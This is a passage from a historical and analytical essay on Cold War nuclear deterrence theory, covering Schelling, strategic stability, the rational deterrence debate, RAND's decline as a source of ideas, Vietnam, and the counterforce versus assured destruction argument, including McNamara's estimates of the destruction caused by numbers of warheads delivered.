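Paul Nitze, then an assistant secretary of defense, called this "a mug's game" and thought it would end in disaster. If the Americans used three weapons, he told an interviewer in 1983, the Soviets might use six and the Americans would then use twelve. Eventually one side would give up on sending messages and use whatever advantage it had to strike first.

Nitze was speaking more than twenty years after the crisis, and hindsight may have sharpened his objection. But the biography *America's Cold Warrior* says he did oppose limited nuclear options for Berlin at the time. He expected Moscow to back down because American forces were superior. On 15 July 1961 he told the Soviet ambassador over lunch that it was not difficult to work out what several thousand megatons would do to Russia. So Nitze was also relying on a nuclear threat, and he had no better answer than Schelling for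 what Washington should do if Moscow ignored it.

Ellsberg's critical risk helps show how far Schelling's two aims conflict. Coercion works by raising the other side's estimate of the risk of war, but stability requires that estimate to stay below the point at which striking first looks better than waiting. In the earlier examples, a 2 per cent risk of war was enough to make Moscow give up on Berlin, while Soviet leaders facing secure American forces would strike first only if they put the chance of an American attack above 90 per cent. The gap between these figures was wide enough for Schelling to recommend both coercion and stability consistently.

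There was much less room in July 1961. The Soviet Union had few intercontinental missiles, so its leaders had reason to fear losing them if they waited. Nobody could know how a nuclear explosion on Soviet soil would change their estimate. They might negotiate if it rose to 3 per cent, but if it rose to 60 per cent, the demonstration might provoke the attack it was meant to make unnecessary. Gavin describes the two goals as in tension, "if not outright contradiction". Tension seems the better word for the theory, but the memo came close to a contradiction, since to follow it Kennedy would have had to frighten Soviet leaders by an amount nobody could measure.

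Betts weakens his own case that deterrence theory was settled early. He writes that theorists never found a consistently rational way to make a nuclear first strike unthinkable between the superpowers yet thinkable in defence of NATO. Analysts in the 1980s studied conventional forces in such detail partly because they had found no solution to this problem.

The Berlin crisis eased for political reasons. Gavin writes that by 1963 the United States had committed to keeping West Germany from acquiring its own nuclear weapons, and the Soviet Union had stopped pressing its demands on the city. He thinks neither Schelling's memo nor the literature on stability helped Kennedy much in finding that bargain.

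### A goal without a definition

Writing in 2013, James Acton found that supporters of strategic stability had never agreed on a single definition, and that many did not define it at all, although Schelling recalled in the same volume that "we all knew what was meant by stability". The disagreement goes back to the beginning. Benjamin Wilson has shown that Jerome Wiesner, an engineer who became Kennedy's science adviser, took his idea of stability from the study of control systems, while Schelling took his from economics.

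In 1965 Glenn Snyder pointed out that if each side is sure the other will not start a nuclear war, both may feel safer fighting a small conventional one. A definition alone would not solve this problem, now known as the stability–instability paradox. Two analysts could agree that neither side would gain from a nuclear first strike and still disagree about whether the situation was stable, because one was thinking about nuclear war and the other about war of any kind.

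The ambiguity had practical effects. During arms control talks, American negotiators suggested that mobile missiles were good for stability because they were hard to destroy. In the 1970s the Soviet Union deployed a mobile missile, the SS-20, within range of Western Europe. Gavin cites the historian Susan Colbourn's observation that Soviet officials could easily argue that it met the Americans' criteria. The missile still alarmed NATO governments, and the dispute grew into the last great superpower crisis of the Cold War.

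### Testing the theory against history

Jervis (1979), in *Deterrence Theory Revisited*, divided the field into three waves. Brodie and a few others made up the first, just after Hiroshima. Schelling, Wohlstetter, Snyder and Kahn belonged to the second, which produced most of the theory. The third began in earnest in the 1970s, when scholars compared the theory with what governments had done. Jervis called deterrence theory the most important American theory of international relations, but complained that nobody had established where it stopped applying. The theory also gave no advice on how to change an opponent's motives or when to offer rewards.

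The main work of the third wave was George and Smoke's *Deterrence in American Foreign Policy* (1974). They examined eleven cases, from the Berlin blockade of 1948 to the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, and asked the same questions about each. This method, which they called focused comparison, provided detail about what each government had known and wanted, but covered too few cases for statistical generalization.

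They found that deterrence seldom failed all at once, and that it typically failed in one of three ways. If the defender seemed to have made no commitment, the challenger might try to seize what it wanted before anyone could respond, as North Korea did in 1950. If the commitment was unclear, the challenger might start with a small, reversible move to see how the defender responded. If the commitment was clear but the defender lacked good ways to honour it, the challenger could apply pressure gradually, as Khrushchev did in 1958 when he gave the Western powers six months to agree to a new status for West Berlin.

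In almost every case the challenger believed it could calculate and control the risks of its chosen option. A threat of massive punishment does little to deter an opponent who can challenge the defender without triggering it. Kaufmann had made much the same argument in 1954, so George and Smoke refined the theory more than they refuted it. But their work did count against the habit of treating deterrence as a single choice between attacking and doing nothing.

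The third wave also qualified Schelling's claim that commitment makes a threat believable. Jervis reported that recent research gave more weight to how much each side already cared about the issue, and that earlier theorists had exaggerated the importance of commitment. Snyder was one of the few in the second wave who saw this. Jervis thought the mistake had done harm, because leaders who believed that every dispute affected their reputation everywhere would fight too hard over places of little value. He considered this a large part of the explanation for American policy in Vietnam.

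Historians have since challenged some of the strategists' evidence. Schelling and his colleagues had drawn lessons about accidental war from the summer of 1914, and about surprise attack from Pearl Harbor. Gavin argues that they misread both. Most historians now think that governments chose war in 1914 and were not simply swept along by their mobilisation timetables. In 1941 the United States had demanded that Japan give up its gains in China and South-East Asia, and both governments knew that this made war very likely, so only the place and timing of the attack surprised Washington.

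If he is right, the strategists overstated how often wars begin by accident. An accidental nuclear war would then be less likely than they thought, though perhaps not by much, because leaders might have only half an hour to decide whether a warning of nuclear attack was real, a deadline no government faced in 1914 or 1941.

### Leaders who would not be deterred

In the 1980s, critics led by the political scientists Richard Ned Lebow and Janice Gross Stein raised a more fundamental objection. They argued that leaders under strong pressure at home often convince themselves that a challenge will succeed, and ignore evidence that it won't. A clearer threat may fail to deter them, and may make things worse by increasing the pressure.

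One of their main examples was Egypt's attack on Israeli forces in 1973. President Anwar Sadat knew that Israel was militarily stronger. But Israel had occupied the Sinai peninsula since 1967, diplomacy had failed to get it back, and he thought he could not leave things as they were. In the inequality for deterrence, let D be what a leader loses by doing nothing. To deter him, p × C must be larger than G + D, not just G. If G is 30, a 10 per cent chance of losing 400 is enough to deter him when D is 0, but not when D is 50.

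The change to the formula is small, and Wohlstetter had already warned that a desperate government might attack because waiting looked worse. The psychological claim went further, implying that a leader with a large D will also tend to underestimate p. Jervis drew on work by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, who found that people take greater risks to avoid a loss than to make an equal gain. Both sides in a crisis may feel they are defending what is rightfully theirs, and so may run more risk than a theorist would expect.

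Defenders of the theory replied in January 1989, when the journal *World Politics* published an exchange known as the rational deterrence debate. Christopher Achen and Duncan Snidal argued that the critics had chosen their cases badly. Most were crises, which usually begin after deterrence has partly failed.

Suppose 100 governments would like to attack a neighbour. Threats deter 90 of them, so no crisis occurs and no historian writes about them. The other ten issue a challenge, and six of those challenges end in war. A scholar who studies only the ten crises will conclude that deterrence fails 60 per cent of the time, though it failed in only six cases out of 100.

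Achen and Snidal also argued that the theory predicted what leaders would do, not how they think, so its predictions could be right even if no leader ever made the calculations. Lebow and Stein answered that anyone who wants to use the theory has to know what the other side values and fears, so errors in judging those things matter a great deal. The theory also becomes impossible to refute if a theorist can adjust those values afterwards to fit whatever happened.

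The selection argument was sound. It undermined any claim that deterrence usually fails, but it did not show that deterrence usually works, because nobody can count how many of the 90 quiet governments would have attacked if there had been no threat. The case studies remained good evidence of how deterrence fails, which is what George and Smoke mainly wanted to learn.

### Forces without orders

Other scholars studied the command systems that would carry out leaders' decisions. By the mid-1960s many strategists considered the second strike secure, since submarines and missiles in hardened silos would survive an attack. In the 1970s John Steinbruner pointed out that surviving weapons are of no use if nobody is left to order their launch. Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer, developed the argument in *Strategic Command and Control* (1985). An attack on a fairly small number of command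 posts and communication links might leave most American weapons intact but without instructions.

Vulnerable command posts could greatly lower the critical risk. If, in the earlier example of secure American forces, a strike on American command posts had a 70 per cent chance of preventing retaliation, the expected Soviet loss from striking first would fall from 90 to 27, while the loss from being struck first would stay at 100. The critical risk would therefore fall from 90 to 27 per cent, even though every American submarine was still safe. An attack in peacetime would still be reckless, since it would carry a 30 per cent chance of devastating retaliation, but in a severe crisis it might begin to look less dangerous than waiting.

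Governments could protect themselves by launching on warning, before the first enemy missiles arrived, or by letting more officers fire without orders from the top. Both measures make an accidental or unauthorised launch more likely. Paul Bracken's *The Command and Control of Nuclear Forces* (1983) added that each side's warning system monitored the other's forces so closely that an alert by one could set off an alert by the other. Schelling had found the same kind of spiral in his 1958 model, though he had no detailed knowledge of the real systems.

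Betts concluded that the practical limits of command systems had "utterly confounded" much of the accepted logic of stability. That seems right about the version taught in the 1960s, in which analysts mostly counted surviving missiles. But the concept of a second-strike capability remained sound, because Wohlstetter's list of requirements had included receiving the order to retaliate. The research overturned the belief that the superpowers had securely achieved that capability.

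### Repairing the mathematics

Game theorists found a different kind of fault in the comparison many strategists had made between a nuclear crisis and Chicken. In Chicken, two drivers race towards each other and the one who swerves loses. Each driver ranks winning first, then both swerving, then losing, and a crash last. Both swerving corresponds to peace, but a driver who expects the other to swerve does better by going straight, so two rational players would not both swerve.

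Zagare concludes in *Perfect Deterrence Theory* that anyone who uses the game of Chicken to explain the long Cold War peace has to assume that governments are rational when a threat deters them but irrational when they threaten mutual destruction. Even Achen, who defended deterrence theory in 1989, had written in 1987 that it requires nations to sometimes depart from rational self-interest.

Schelling's threat that leaves something to chance was one solution, because a government can rationally run a small risk of a war that it would never choose to start. From the late 1980s Robert Powell modelled cases in which neither side knows how much risk the other will accept, and found that the side with more at stake does not always win. In the Berlin example, Washington stood to lose 50 and could send an armoured column at an expected loss of 20. Sending the column is worthwhile only if Washington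 thinks it has at least a 40 per cent chance of making Moscow back down. If Washington puts the chance at 30 per cent, it will give up the city, even though Moscow values Berlin at only 15. Powell's models kept Schelling's mechanism but gave less reason to hope that it would favour the defender.

Zagare and Marc Kilgour took a different approach in 2000. They let each side's preferences vary and allowed only threats that a rational government would carry out. They called a threat credible if the side making it would rather fight than give in, and capable if the other side would rather keep the status quo than fight.

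In one of their games, with Berlin as the example, Moscow decides whether to demand that Western troops leave the city. If it does, Washington concedes or resists. If Washington resists, Moscow backs down or fights. Each side knows the other's preferences.

| Preferences | What rational players do |
|---|---|
| Washington would fight rather than concede, but Moscow prefers war to the status quo | Moscow makes the demand, Washington resists and they fight |
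| Each side would rather give in than fight | Moscow knows it would have to back down, so it makes no demand |
| Washington would rather concede than fight, and Moscow would fight rather than back down | Moscow makes the demand and Washington concedes |

Deterrence fails in the top row even though Washington's threat is credible. It succeeds in the middle row, where Washington's threat is not credible, because Moscow's is not credible either. Zagare concludes that credibility is neither necessary nor sufficient for deterrence, and that a capable threat is necessary but not sufficient. When the players are uncertain about each other, the same conditions often allow both peace and all-out war, so he rejects the view that nuclear war is almost impossible because it would be so destructive.

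This corrected an error in reasoning, but some of what was new was the presentation rather than the ideas. Zagare argues that making war more damaging can weaken extended deterrence, because it makes the defender less willing to fight. Kaufmann had used a similar argument against massive retaliation in 1954. Zagare's picture of "classical" theory also draws heavily on writers such as Kenneth Waltz, who thought the spread of nuclear weapons could make the world safer. Many golden age strategists were much less confident that the nuclear balance was stable.

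The formal theorists did make their claims easier to test. Paul Senese and Stephen Quackenbush predicted that settlements imposed by one side would last longer than negotiated ones, because only the loser would want to overturn them. Data on 2,536 settlements of conflicts between states from 1816 to 1992 supported this. Vesna Danilovic found that a state's interests in a region predicted the outcome of attempts at extended deterrence better than the bargaining tactics Schelling had recommended. Zagare, who reports these results, helped create the theory he is judging. But Danilovic's finding agrees with what Jervis had reported from historical cases in 1979, and this agreement makes it more convincing because the two methods have such different weaknesses.

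### Concepts, models, evidence and policy

The concepts of deterrence theory were largely settled by the mid-1960s, with the important exception of stability. Later critics attacked claims about credibility, commitment and the second strike, which they could do only because everyone knew what those terms meant.

Deterrence models were about half settled by the mid-1960s. Specialists broadly agreed on how two states with secure nuclear forces could deter direct attacks on each other, and later work mostly added conditions, such as a command system that survives an attack. No model showed convincingly how a state could protect its allies with a threat that would be suicidal to carry out. Powell and Zagare later explained more precisely when such a threat might work, but in both accounts the answer depends on what each side believes about the other.

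The empirical claims were not settled, and many strategists were too confident about them. Egeland and colleagues argue that the field's supposed axioms are hypotheses. They see little evidence in Soviet archives that Moscow would have attacked Western Europe if there had been no nuclear deterrent. This lack of evidence supports their argument less than it seems to, because a government that had been deterred might also have left few records of wanting to attack. Freedman and Jeffrey Michaels claim only that the record "suggests – even if it cannot prove" that fear of nuclear disaster made governments more cautious.

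Policy was not settled. *Rethinking the Bomb* (2019) describes resisting vulnerability as a constant aim of American nuclear policy during the Cold War and since. In the 1960s, officials talked publicly about assured destruction while military planners continued to target Soviet nuclear forces.

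## Why did new ideas slow down after 1965?

Policy arguments continued through the 1960s, but new concepts were already becoming rare. Of the thirteen ideas from Brodie's in 1946 to Kahn's ladder in 1965, none appeared between 1962 and 1964. A different list might include Snyder's paradox about small wars, from 1965, and Schelling's fullest account of coercion, from 1966. But it would be hard to draw up a list with as many new ideas from the decade after 1965 as from the decade before.

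Many of the ideas came from RAND, which changed a great deal in the 1960s, so the search for a cause usually starts there.

### What made RAND productive

General Henry Arnold, who led the US Army Air Forces in the Second World War, wanted scientists to keep working on military problems in peacetime. RAND began in 1946 as a division of the Douglas Aircraft Company and became an independent non-profit organisation in 1948. The Air Force paid for nearly everything but gave only loose directions. *The Cold War, RAND, and the generation of knowledge, 1946-1962* (Hounshell, 1997) quotes a contract that asked for "independent objective analyses" and left the subjects open. Staff liked to call RAND a university without students. Invention & Technology's *How Rand Invented The Postwar World* suggests that such freedom can attract first-rate researchers more than money or power can, and notes that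 armed forces have rarely offered it.

RAND defended its independence. In the early 1960s Congress pressed the Air Force to spend less on consultants, and the Air Force secretary, Eugene Zuckert, tried to rein RAND in. RAND's president, Frank Collbohm, told him that the Air Force could either give RAND what it wanted or close it at once. Zuckert's deputy complained that he had a gun at his head, but agreed to keep the old terms.

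The Air Force also put up with expensive failures. RAND's first big "systems analysis", a calculation meant to find the best combination of weapons and tactics for a given budget, compared more than 400,000 combinations of bombers and bombs. It recommended a huge fleet of cheap, old-fashioned aircraft and did not account for how little bomb material the United States had. Air Force officers, most of them pilots, hated the recommendation. After a second broad study, on air defence, also failed in 1951, RAND gave up on a general theory of air warfare and turned to narrower problems where the gains might be large. One of these was where to base the bombers, a study Betts uses as an example of how theoretical insights often come from working on a concrete choice.

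Social scientists were a small minority at RAND. In early 1949 the missile, electronics and aircraft departments received 62 per cent of its research budget, while economics and social science together received 17 per cent. But the mix of disciplines gave strategists colleagues who knew what the weapons could do, some of whom had access to nuclear secrets. In 1954 Bruno Augenstein, of the electronics department, saw data suggesting that hydrogen bombs would be lighter and more powerful than expected. Long-range missiles had seemed too inaccurate to be much use, but a bomb that powerful did not have to land close to its target. His report helped persuade a government committee to recommend building an intercontinental missile straight away. Herman Kahn's work on surviving a nuclear war also began with classified research, in his case on what the bombs did to buildings and people.

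The subject helped too, since no general had experience of nuclear war with which to refute a civilian's deductions.

RAND's working conditions can't explain the whole golden age, since Kaufmann and Snyder did important work at Princeton. Schelling's *A Tribute to Bernard Brodie and (Incidentally) to RAND* (1979) describes a profession spread across Yale, Princeton, MIT, Harvard and several research laboratories, whose leading members came to know one another during the 1950s. Hounshell adds that judging RAND by its bomber study gives a misleading picture of the whole organization. Much of RAND's best work was in fields such as computing and mathematics.

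### From advisers to officials

In 1961 President Kennedy appointed Robert McNamara, the president of the Ford Motor Company, as secretary of defense. McNamara liked quantitative analysis and hired many RAND researchers to help him run the Pentagon. One of the new officials, Alain Enthoven, had worked at RAND from 1956 to 1960. According to American Heritage, he and his young colleagues, nicknamed the Whiz Kids, applied statistics to decisions that the military services had made through intuition and political bargaining. Their methods and occasional lack of tact made them enemies.

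The field probably lost some ideas when strategists joined the government, because officials have little time to write theory and less freedom to criticize the policy they are carrying out. Kaufmann, who became known in 1954 for criticizing the government's strategy, identified closely with McNamara's strategy in the 1960s.

It also damaged RAND's relations with its main customer, the Air Force. McNamara's new staff imposed budgeting methods that RAND's economists had designed for the Air Force, which had rejected them. His office then began paying for RAND research that often contradicted the Air Force's views. Hounshell argues that this alienated the Air Force, which built up its own analytical staff, and that RAND responded by deciding in 1966 to expand into domestic social policy. In 1968 it set up an institute with New York City to improve the city's management. By the late 1970s RAND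 was spending as much on domestic research as on national security.

Betts writes that by then RAND was as much a bureaucratic contract research organisation as a think tank, and that economists had almost vanished from the academic study of military affairs. He says nobody replaced them partly because American universities had no departments of strategy or military science. Economists had worked on the subject as consultants or by moving to RAND or Washington. They had never made it a field within economics, so when they lost interest, no economics department had a post in strategy to fill.

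RAND stayed influential after its flow of new ideas slowed. Austin Long writes in his history for RAND that its influence was in some ways higher than ever in the mid-1970s, when James Schlesinger, its former director of strategic studies, was secretary of defense. RAND's analysts were then helping to design plans for limited nuclear strikes, an idea that Schelling and Kahn had discussed around 1960. So a loss of government interest can't by itself explain the slowdown.

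### Vietnam

After the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, competition between the superpowers shifted towards poorer countries, and so did the attention of many strategists. Some applied Schelling's ideas about coercion to the war in Vietnam.

John McNaughton, Schelling's friend and protégé, was an assistant secretary of defense under President Johnson. *Strategic Stability and Its Limits* describes how the administration used McNaughton's plans to apply Schelling's theory to the bombing of North Vietnam, which began in 1965. The aim was to make the government in Hanoi stop supporting the Viet Cong, the communist insurgents in the South, rather than to defeat North Vietnam's army. The bombing was supposed to be measured and to increase in steps, so that Hanoi would see how much worse things could get and give in. Schelling thought a similar campaign might one day be necessary against China, and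 that the United States would then be sure to consider nuclear weapons.

A simple calculation shows how such a campaign could fail. Suppose Hanoi valued victory in the South at 500, lost 10 a month to the bombing and expected the Americans to give up after 30 months. It would expect to lose 300 and would keep fighting. If the Americans doubled the bombing, the expected loss would rise to 600, which ought to be enough to make Hanoi stop. But if Hanoi thought that heavier bombing would turn American voters against the war within 20 months, it would expect to lose only 400 and would still keep fighting. Starting gently also gave Hanoi time to adapt, which reduced the damage from each later step.

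Hanoi kept supporting the insurgents. This was strong evidence against the administration's estimate of how much North Vietnam would endure, but weaker evidence against the concept of compellence, which does not specify how much harm is enough. Many critics nevertheless blamed the theorists. In an account of the war in The Wilson Quarterly, a soldier accused Schelling and Robert Osgood of assuming that nuclear weapons had made all earlier battlefield experience irrelevant, and of encouraging politicians to fine-tune the war from Washington while ignoring public opinion and the needs of the troops.

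Thomson (1968), in *How Could Vietnam Happen*, made a different accusation, that strategists and social scientists had developed theories of how to fight guerrillas and that some of them joined the Kennedy administration eager to try out those theories. Betts partly disagrees. He finds that most theories of counterinsurgency came from practitioners, including French and British veterans of colonial wars, while academic writers on limited war had mostly been thinking about Korea and Europe. He instead criticizes strategists for giving overwhelming attention to the least likely kind of war and being late to study the most likely kind.

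Some strategists thought people were learning the wrong lessons from Vietnam. Albert Wohlstetter, who had disagreed with American policy there, told a conference in June 1968 that the "lessons" of the war might turn out to be its worst disaster. His paper is available as RAND's *On Vietnam and Bureaucracy*.

The damage to the field's standing was still serious. A reviewer in The New York Review of Books questioned the position of civilian strategists whose nominally independent institutes could not survive long without government contracts. In 1971 Daniel Ellsberg, by then at MIT, leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. Long writes that the leak and the war estranged RAND from the universities. Many universities banned classified research, and many academics avoided defence issues altogether.

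### What strategists thought had gone wrong

Hedley Bull, an Australian scholar of international relations, wrote about the field's critics in 1968. He thought the field's position would always be insecure because strategists say what a state should do with its military force, and people would disagree about the value of that expertise even if they agreed on the value of doctors or architects.

Colin Gray was harsher in his 1971 essay *What RAND Hath Wrought*. He argued that civilian strategists had tried to serve both scholarship and government, and had done worse at each as a result. Bernard Brodie took up the subject in the same magazine a few months later, in an article called *Why Were We So (Strategically) Wrong?*

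Brodie was disappointed partly with the results of his own advice. In 1949 he had urged students of strategy to learn from economics, because choosing weapons is largely a matter of using limited resources well. By the time he left RAND for the University of California in 1966, he thought the economists had taken this approach much too far. Betts quotes his complaint about their "astonishing lack of political sense" and their ignorance of diplomatic and military history. Brodie believed that people trained in a highly developed science tend to look down on other subjects.

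All three were mainly explaining why strategists had lost respect or given bad advice, which is a slightly different question from why they had stopped having new ideas. But Brodie's complaint suggests an answer. If the economists had run out of ideas their own methods could produce, historians and political scientists might have found new ones.

For about a decade, very few people tried to develop new ideas. Détente, the easing of tension between the superpowers, made deterrence seem less urgent. Betts finds little serious work on military affairs in universities from the late 1960s to the late 1970s, apart from studies of arms control. The Ford Foundation paid for research centres at Harvard, Stanford, MIT and Cornell that concentrated on arms control. Betts considers much of their work valuable, but says it extended earlier ideas and was mostly technical and lacking in history. Other scholars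 wanted international relations to pay more attention to trade and economic interdependence because they thought military force was becoming less useful.

### Four explanations

These events suggest several possible reasons for the slowdown. Strategists may have already found the main ideas. The institutions that produced them may have decayed. Governments and universities may have lost interest as the danger seemed to recede. Or the weapons may have stopped changing in ways that raised new problems. Each explanation implies a different time for the slowdown and a different result when interest returned around 1979.

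| Explanation | When ideas should have slowed | What the revival should have produced |
|---|---|---|
| Strategists had found the main ideas | Early 1960s, even if money and danger stayed high | Refinements and better evidence |
| The institutions decayed | Some years after 1961, and more sharply after 1966 | New concepts, but only if the old working conditions returned |
| The perceived threat fell | After 1963, and more sharply around 1970 | New concepts, soon after tension rose |
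| Weapons stopped changing in ways that mattered | Early 1960s, once long-range missiles and missile submarines were in service | Refinements, until a new weapon changed the problem |

The fall in the perceived threat does not explain the start of the slowdown well. The Berlin crisis of 1961 and the Cuban crisis of 1962 were probably the most dangerous moments of the Cold War, yet no new core idea appeared in the next two years. Allowing for publication delays weakens the explanation further, because strategists would have begun work published in 1963 when tension was rising.

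The Vietnam War also came too late to have started the slowdown. *The Scientific Strategists Follow the Economists to an Intellectual Dead End*, a chapter by the political scientist Michael Desch, dates the golden age from 1945 to 1961, and American ground troops began fighting in Vietnam only in 1965. The war better explains why the slump was so deep and lasted so long.

The revival of strategic studies in the 1980s suggests that danger and money are not enough to produce new concepts. Superpower tension rose again at the end of Jimmy Carter's presidency, and universities that had lost interest in strategy rushed to hire people who studied it. During President Reagan's military build-up, national security research rose from about half of RAND's budget to roughly 80 per cent, but the decade did not become a second golden age.

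Betts finds that the most novel work was empirical. In the 1970s governments released secrets from the Second World War, including the breaking of German codes, and Congress investigated the American intelligence agencies. Scholars used the new material to study why governments fail to see attacks coming. Others checked the official figures on conventional forces and asked whether NATO could stop a Soviet invasion without nuclear weapons. A third group compared historical cases to learn what makes armies effective.

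This record is strong evidence that the perceived threat doesn't explain new ideas, though it still explains attention to the subject very well. Betts thinks academic support for the subject rises and falls with the danger of war. He gives the end of the Cold War as another example, when research on the operational questions of the 1980s stopped almost completely. He names two books from 1991, on unintended escalation and on military command, that he thinks would have been blockbusters a few years earlier. The Los Angeles Times' *Rand Rethinks Itself* similarly reported in 1998 that RAND's social scientists were getting a growing share of the attention now that the Soviet threat had gone.

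The institutional explanation fits the 1980s revival better, because funding returned without the working conditions of the 1950s. The new researchers were mostly political scientists with university careers, and few of them worked alongside nuclear weapons physicists. Jackson, in *The "Relevance Question" in Security Studies*, reports Desch's view that the professionalisation of political science has made security scholars less useful to policymakers. That could help explain why universities did not take over RAND's old role, but it is less useful for explaining the early 1960s, when RAND still had its freedom and much of its staff.

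The 1980s are evidence against Brodie's diagnosis. Betts thinks the field became better at combining rigorous analysis with history and politics, as Brodie had wanted, yet new concepts were still scarce.

### Had strategists found the main ideas?

Strategists may have found most of the main ideas by the early 1960s, which would explain both the timing of the slowdown and the empirical turn. Many years after Hiroshima, Brodie wrote in *The Development of Nuclear Strategy* that deterrence was still the dominant concept and that it had appeared "almost at once". He had published his first paper on it in the autumn of 1945. Betts argues that a theory may last because it is good, in reply to critics who complain that the theory has hardly advanced. He regards refining earlier breakthroughs as a form of progress.

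However, a field can run out of ideas without solving its problems. Researchers may move on because they are stuck or because they have finished, and nobody had solved the problem of defending NATO.

Scholars may also move on because they wrongly believe they have finished. Gavin argues in *History and the Unanswered Questions of the Nuclear Age* that much research assumes somebody has already answered the most important questions, such as whether nuclear weapons prevented a third world war. If he is right, part of the slowdown came from scholars who had stopped looking, and we can't tell from a count of new ideas how much they might have found if they had continued.

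The technological explanation has nearly the same timing. Arms Control Wonk's *Brodie Wonkathon* (2012) attributes some of Brodie's success to luck, because he was writing when military revolutions came with "dizzying frequency". He wrote one book when the atomic bomb was new and another when the long-range missile was new. Later weapons raised fewer new questions. Strategists could use concepts developed for bombers to analyse even the danger from the accurate multiple-warhead missiles that arrived in the 1970s.

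Strategists did not always have to wait for new weapons to develop new ideas, though. Wohlstetter's team explained why it was important for nuclear forces to survive an attack before either side had an intercontinental missile, and the idea remained useful longer than their proposals for protecting bombers. This suggests that a few large changes in technology were enough to reveal the main problems, after which even important new weapons mostly changed the numbers.

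### What the evidence cannot separate

Several possible causes of the slowdown occurred at about the same time, so they are hard to separate. In 1960 the first American missile submarine went on patrol, and Schelling and Kahn published their most important books. In 1961 many of RAND's strategists left for the Pentagon. A slowdown beginning in 1962 could therefore reflect a mature technology, a nearly complete set of ideas, or the loss of the people most likely to extend it. Research started before 1961 should have kept appearing for a while after the strategists left, which slightly weakens the case that their departure caused the slowdown. But this argument depends on a three-year gap in a short list, and one more good idea in 1963 would invalidate it.

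The revival doesn't separate these explanations either. Researchers may have turned to evidence in 1980 because little theory remained to be done, because archives had just opened, or because historians and political scientists had replaced the economists and mathematicians. All three were true at once, and nobody tested how a group like the RAND of 1955 would have approached the problems of 1980.

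The most likely explanation is that strategists had already found most of the ideas to be drawn from the weapons of 1960, and that changes at RAND and in the universities slowed the discovery of the rest. The weakest part of this explanation is that it separates ideas from technology. Testing it would require a new weapon that changed the nuclear problem as much as the long-range missile did, and none appeared before the Cold War ended.

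## Why did the argument over counterforce and assured destruction keep returning?

Missiles became much more accurate between 1965 and the end of the Cold War, which produced few new concepts but kept reviving an old argument. One camp wanted the United States to aim mainly at enemy nuclear forces, so that it would suffer less in a war. The other camp thought both sides would remain able to destroy each other whatever Washington did, and that American policy should accept this. Officials argued about it in 1962, 1974 and 1980, and are arguing about it again in 2026.

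### The two cases

The case for damage limitation is mostly about allies. In the earlier Berlin example, Washington would lose 50 units if the city fell and 1,000 in an all-out war, so it could accept up to a 5 per cent risk of war to save the city. If it could cut its losses in a war to 250, it could accept a 20 per cent risk. Moscow could make the same calculation, and would have more reason to believe American promises to defend allies.

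Critics of counterforce argue that Washington can't cut its losses by nearly that much, and that trying to is dangerous. An opponent can often add warheads for less than it costs to destroy or intercept them. If American losses fell only to 900, the acceptable risk would rise from 5 per cent to about 5.6. Weapons able to destroy the opponent's missiles would also give both sides more reason to fire first in a crisis.

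Critics of damage limitation also argue that Washington can protect its allies without it. *Just Like Yesterday?* (Avey 2023), a review of four recent books on nuclear weapons, recounts Robert Jervis's view that the side defending the status quo has a bargaining advantage, which mutual vulnerability magnifies. The defender usually cares more about the outcome, as Washington did in the Berlin example, and so can accept more risk than the challenger even without limiting damage. If both sides cared equally, though, lower American losses would give Washington the advantage.

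So a lot depends on whether the defender really cares more. Avey notes that two of the books use the superpower crises of 1958 to 1962 to show how hard it can be to tell who is defending the status quo.

### "No cities"

Robert McNamara initially favored counterforce. The nuclear war plan he inherited in 1961, the Single Integrated Operational Plan (SIOP), called for firing the whole arsenal at once if the Soviet Union attacked. A history in Air & Space Forces Magazine that is sympathetic to counterforce says he regarded this as "spasm war".

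In May 1962, Robert McNamara told NATO ministers in Athens that the United States would fight a nuclear war more like a conventional one, by attacking the enemy's forces. He made the argument public in a June speech at Ann Arbor, Michigan. The abridged text, *McNamara's "No Cities" Speech* (2011), gives the main objective as the "destruction of the enemy's forces, not of his civilian population". The United States would keep enough weapons in reserve to destroy Soviet cities later, which would give Moscow a strong reason to spare American ones.

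The plan needed Soviet cooperation. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Philosophy of the Secretary of Defense on Nuclear War* (1966), a digest of McNamara's statements, records no Soviet response to the offer. It also expresses doubt that the Soviet Union could destroy American bases without seriously damaging nearby cities, or that Washington would recognise the attempt.

American strikes had the same problem. According to the National Security Archive (2018), a 1962 estimate put Soviet deaths from a surprise American attack on military and urban targets at 70 million. The Pentagon estimated that an attack on military targets alone, with weapons exploding at ground level, would kill 55 million. If the two figures are comparable, sparing the cities would have reduced deaths by about a fifth.

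Several European governments disliked the new policy too, especially the French, who wanted an automatic American response to any attack on Europe. In the United States, the Air Force could use counterforce to justify a bigger budget, since every new Soviet missile was another target. Air & Space Forces Magazine says McNamara switched to assured destruction in December 1963 and announced it in February 1965.

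### How much destruction was enough?

McNamara set out his reasons in a top-secret memo to President Johnson in December 1964, the Department of Defense's *Recommended FY 1966-1970 Programs for Strategic Offensive Forces*. He wanted the United States to be able to destroy the Soviet Union and China as "viable societies" even after a well-planned surprise attack. He admitted that nobody could say precisely how much destruction this required, but he thought it reasonable to assume that the Soviet Union would no longer be viable if it lost a quarter of its population and more than two-thirds of its industry.

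The Pentagon later lowered its standard for assured destruction to destroying 20 to 25 per cent of the population and half of industry. The State Department's *Editorial Note* reports that two of McNamara's former officials, Alain Enthoven and Wayne Smith, described this standard in their book as a judgement by the secretary that the president, Congress and apparently the public accepted.

The memo included estimates of what different numbers of one-megaton warheads would do to Soviet cities if they reached their targets:

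| Warheads delivered | Soviet population killed | Soviet industry destroyed |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 11% | 50% |
| 200 | 19% | 65% |
| 400 | 28% | 74% |
| 800 | 39% | 77% |
| 1,200 | 45% | 79% |
| 1,600 | 49% | 80% |

The second hundred warheads kill another 8 per cent of the population, while the 400 added between 1,200 and 1,600 kill another 4 per cent. The returns fall because each additional warhead goes to a smaller city. After about 850 warheads, the targets are towns of fewer than 20,000 people.

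These figures gave McNamara a reason to stop buying more strategic weapons. He calculated that the missiles the government had already authorised could absorb a Soviet first strike and still kill 105 million people and destroy 78 per cent of Soviet industry. The Air Force wanted 200 new bombers, which would have cost about $9 billion to $11.5 billion and added very little to this damage. Between the 1962 and 1967 budgets, spending on strategic offensive forces fell from $7.6 billion to $5.1 billion, while total defence spending rose by more than a third.

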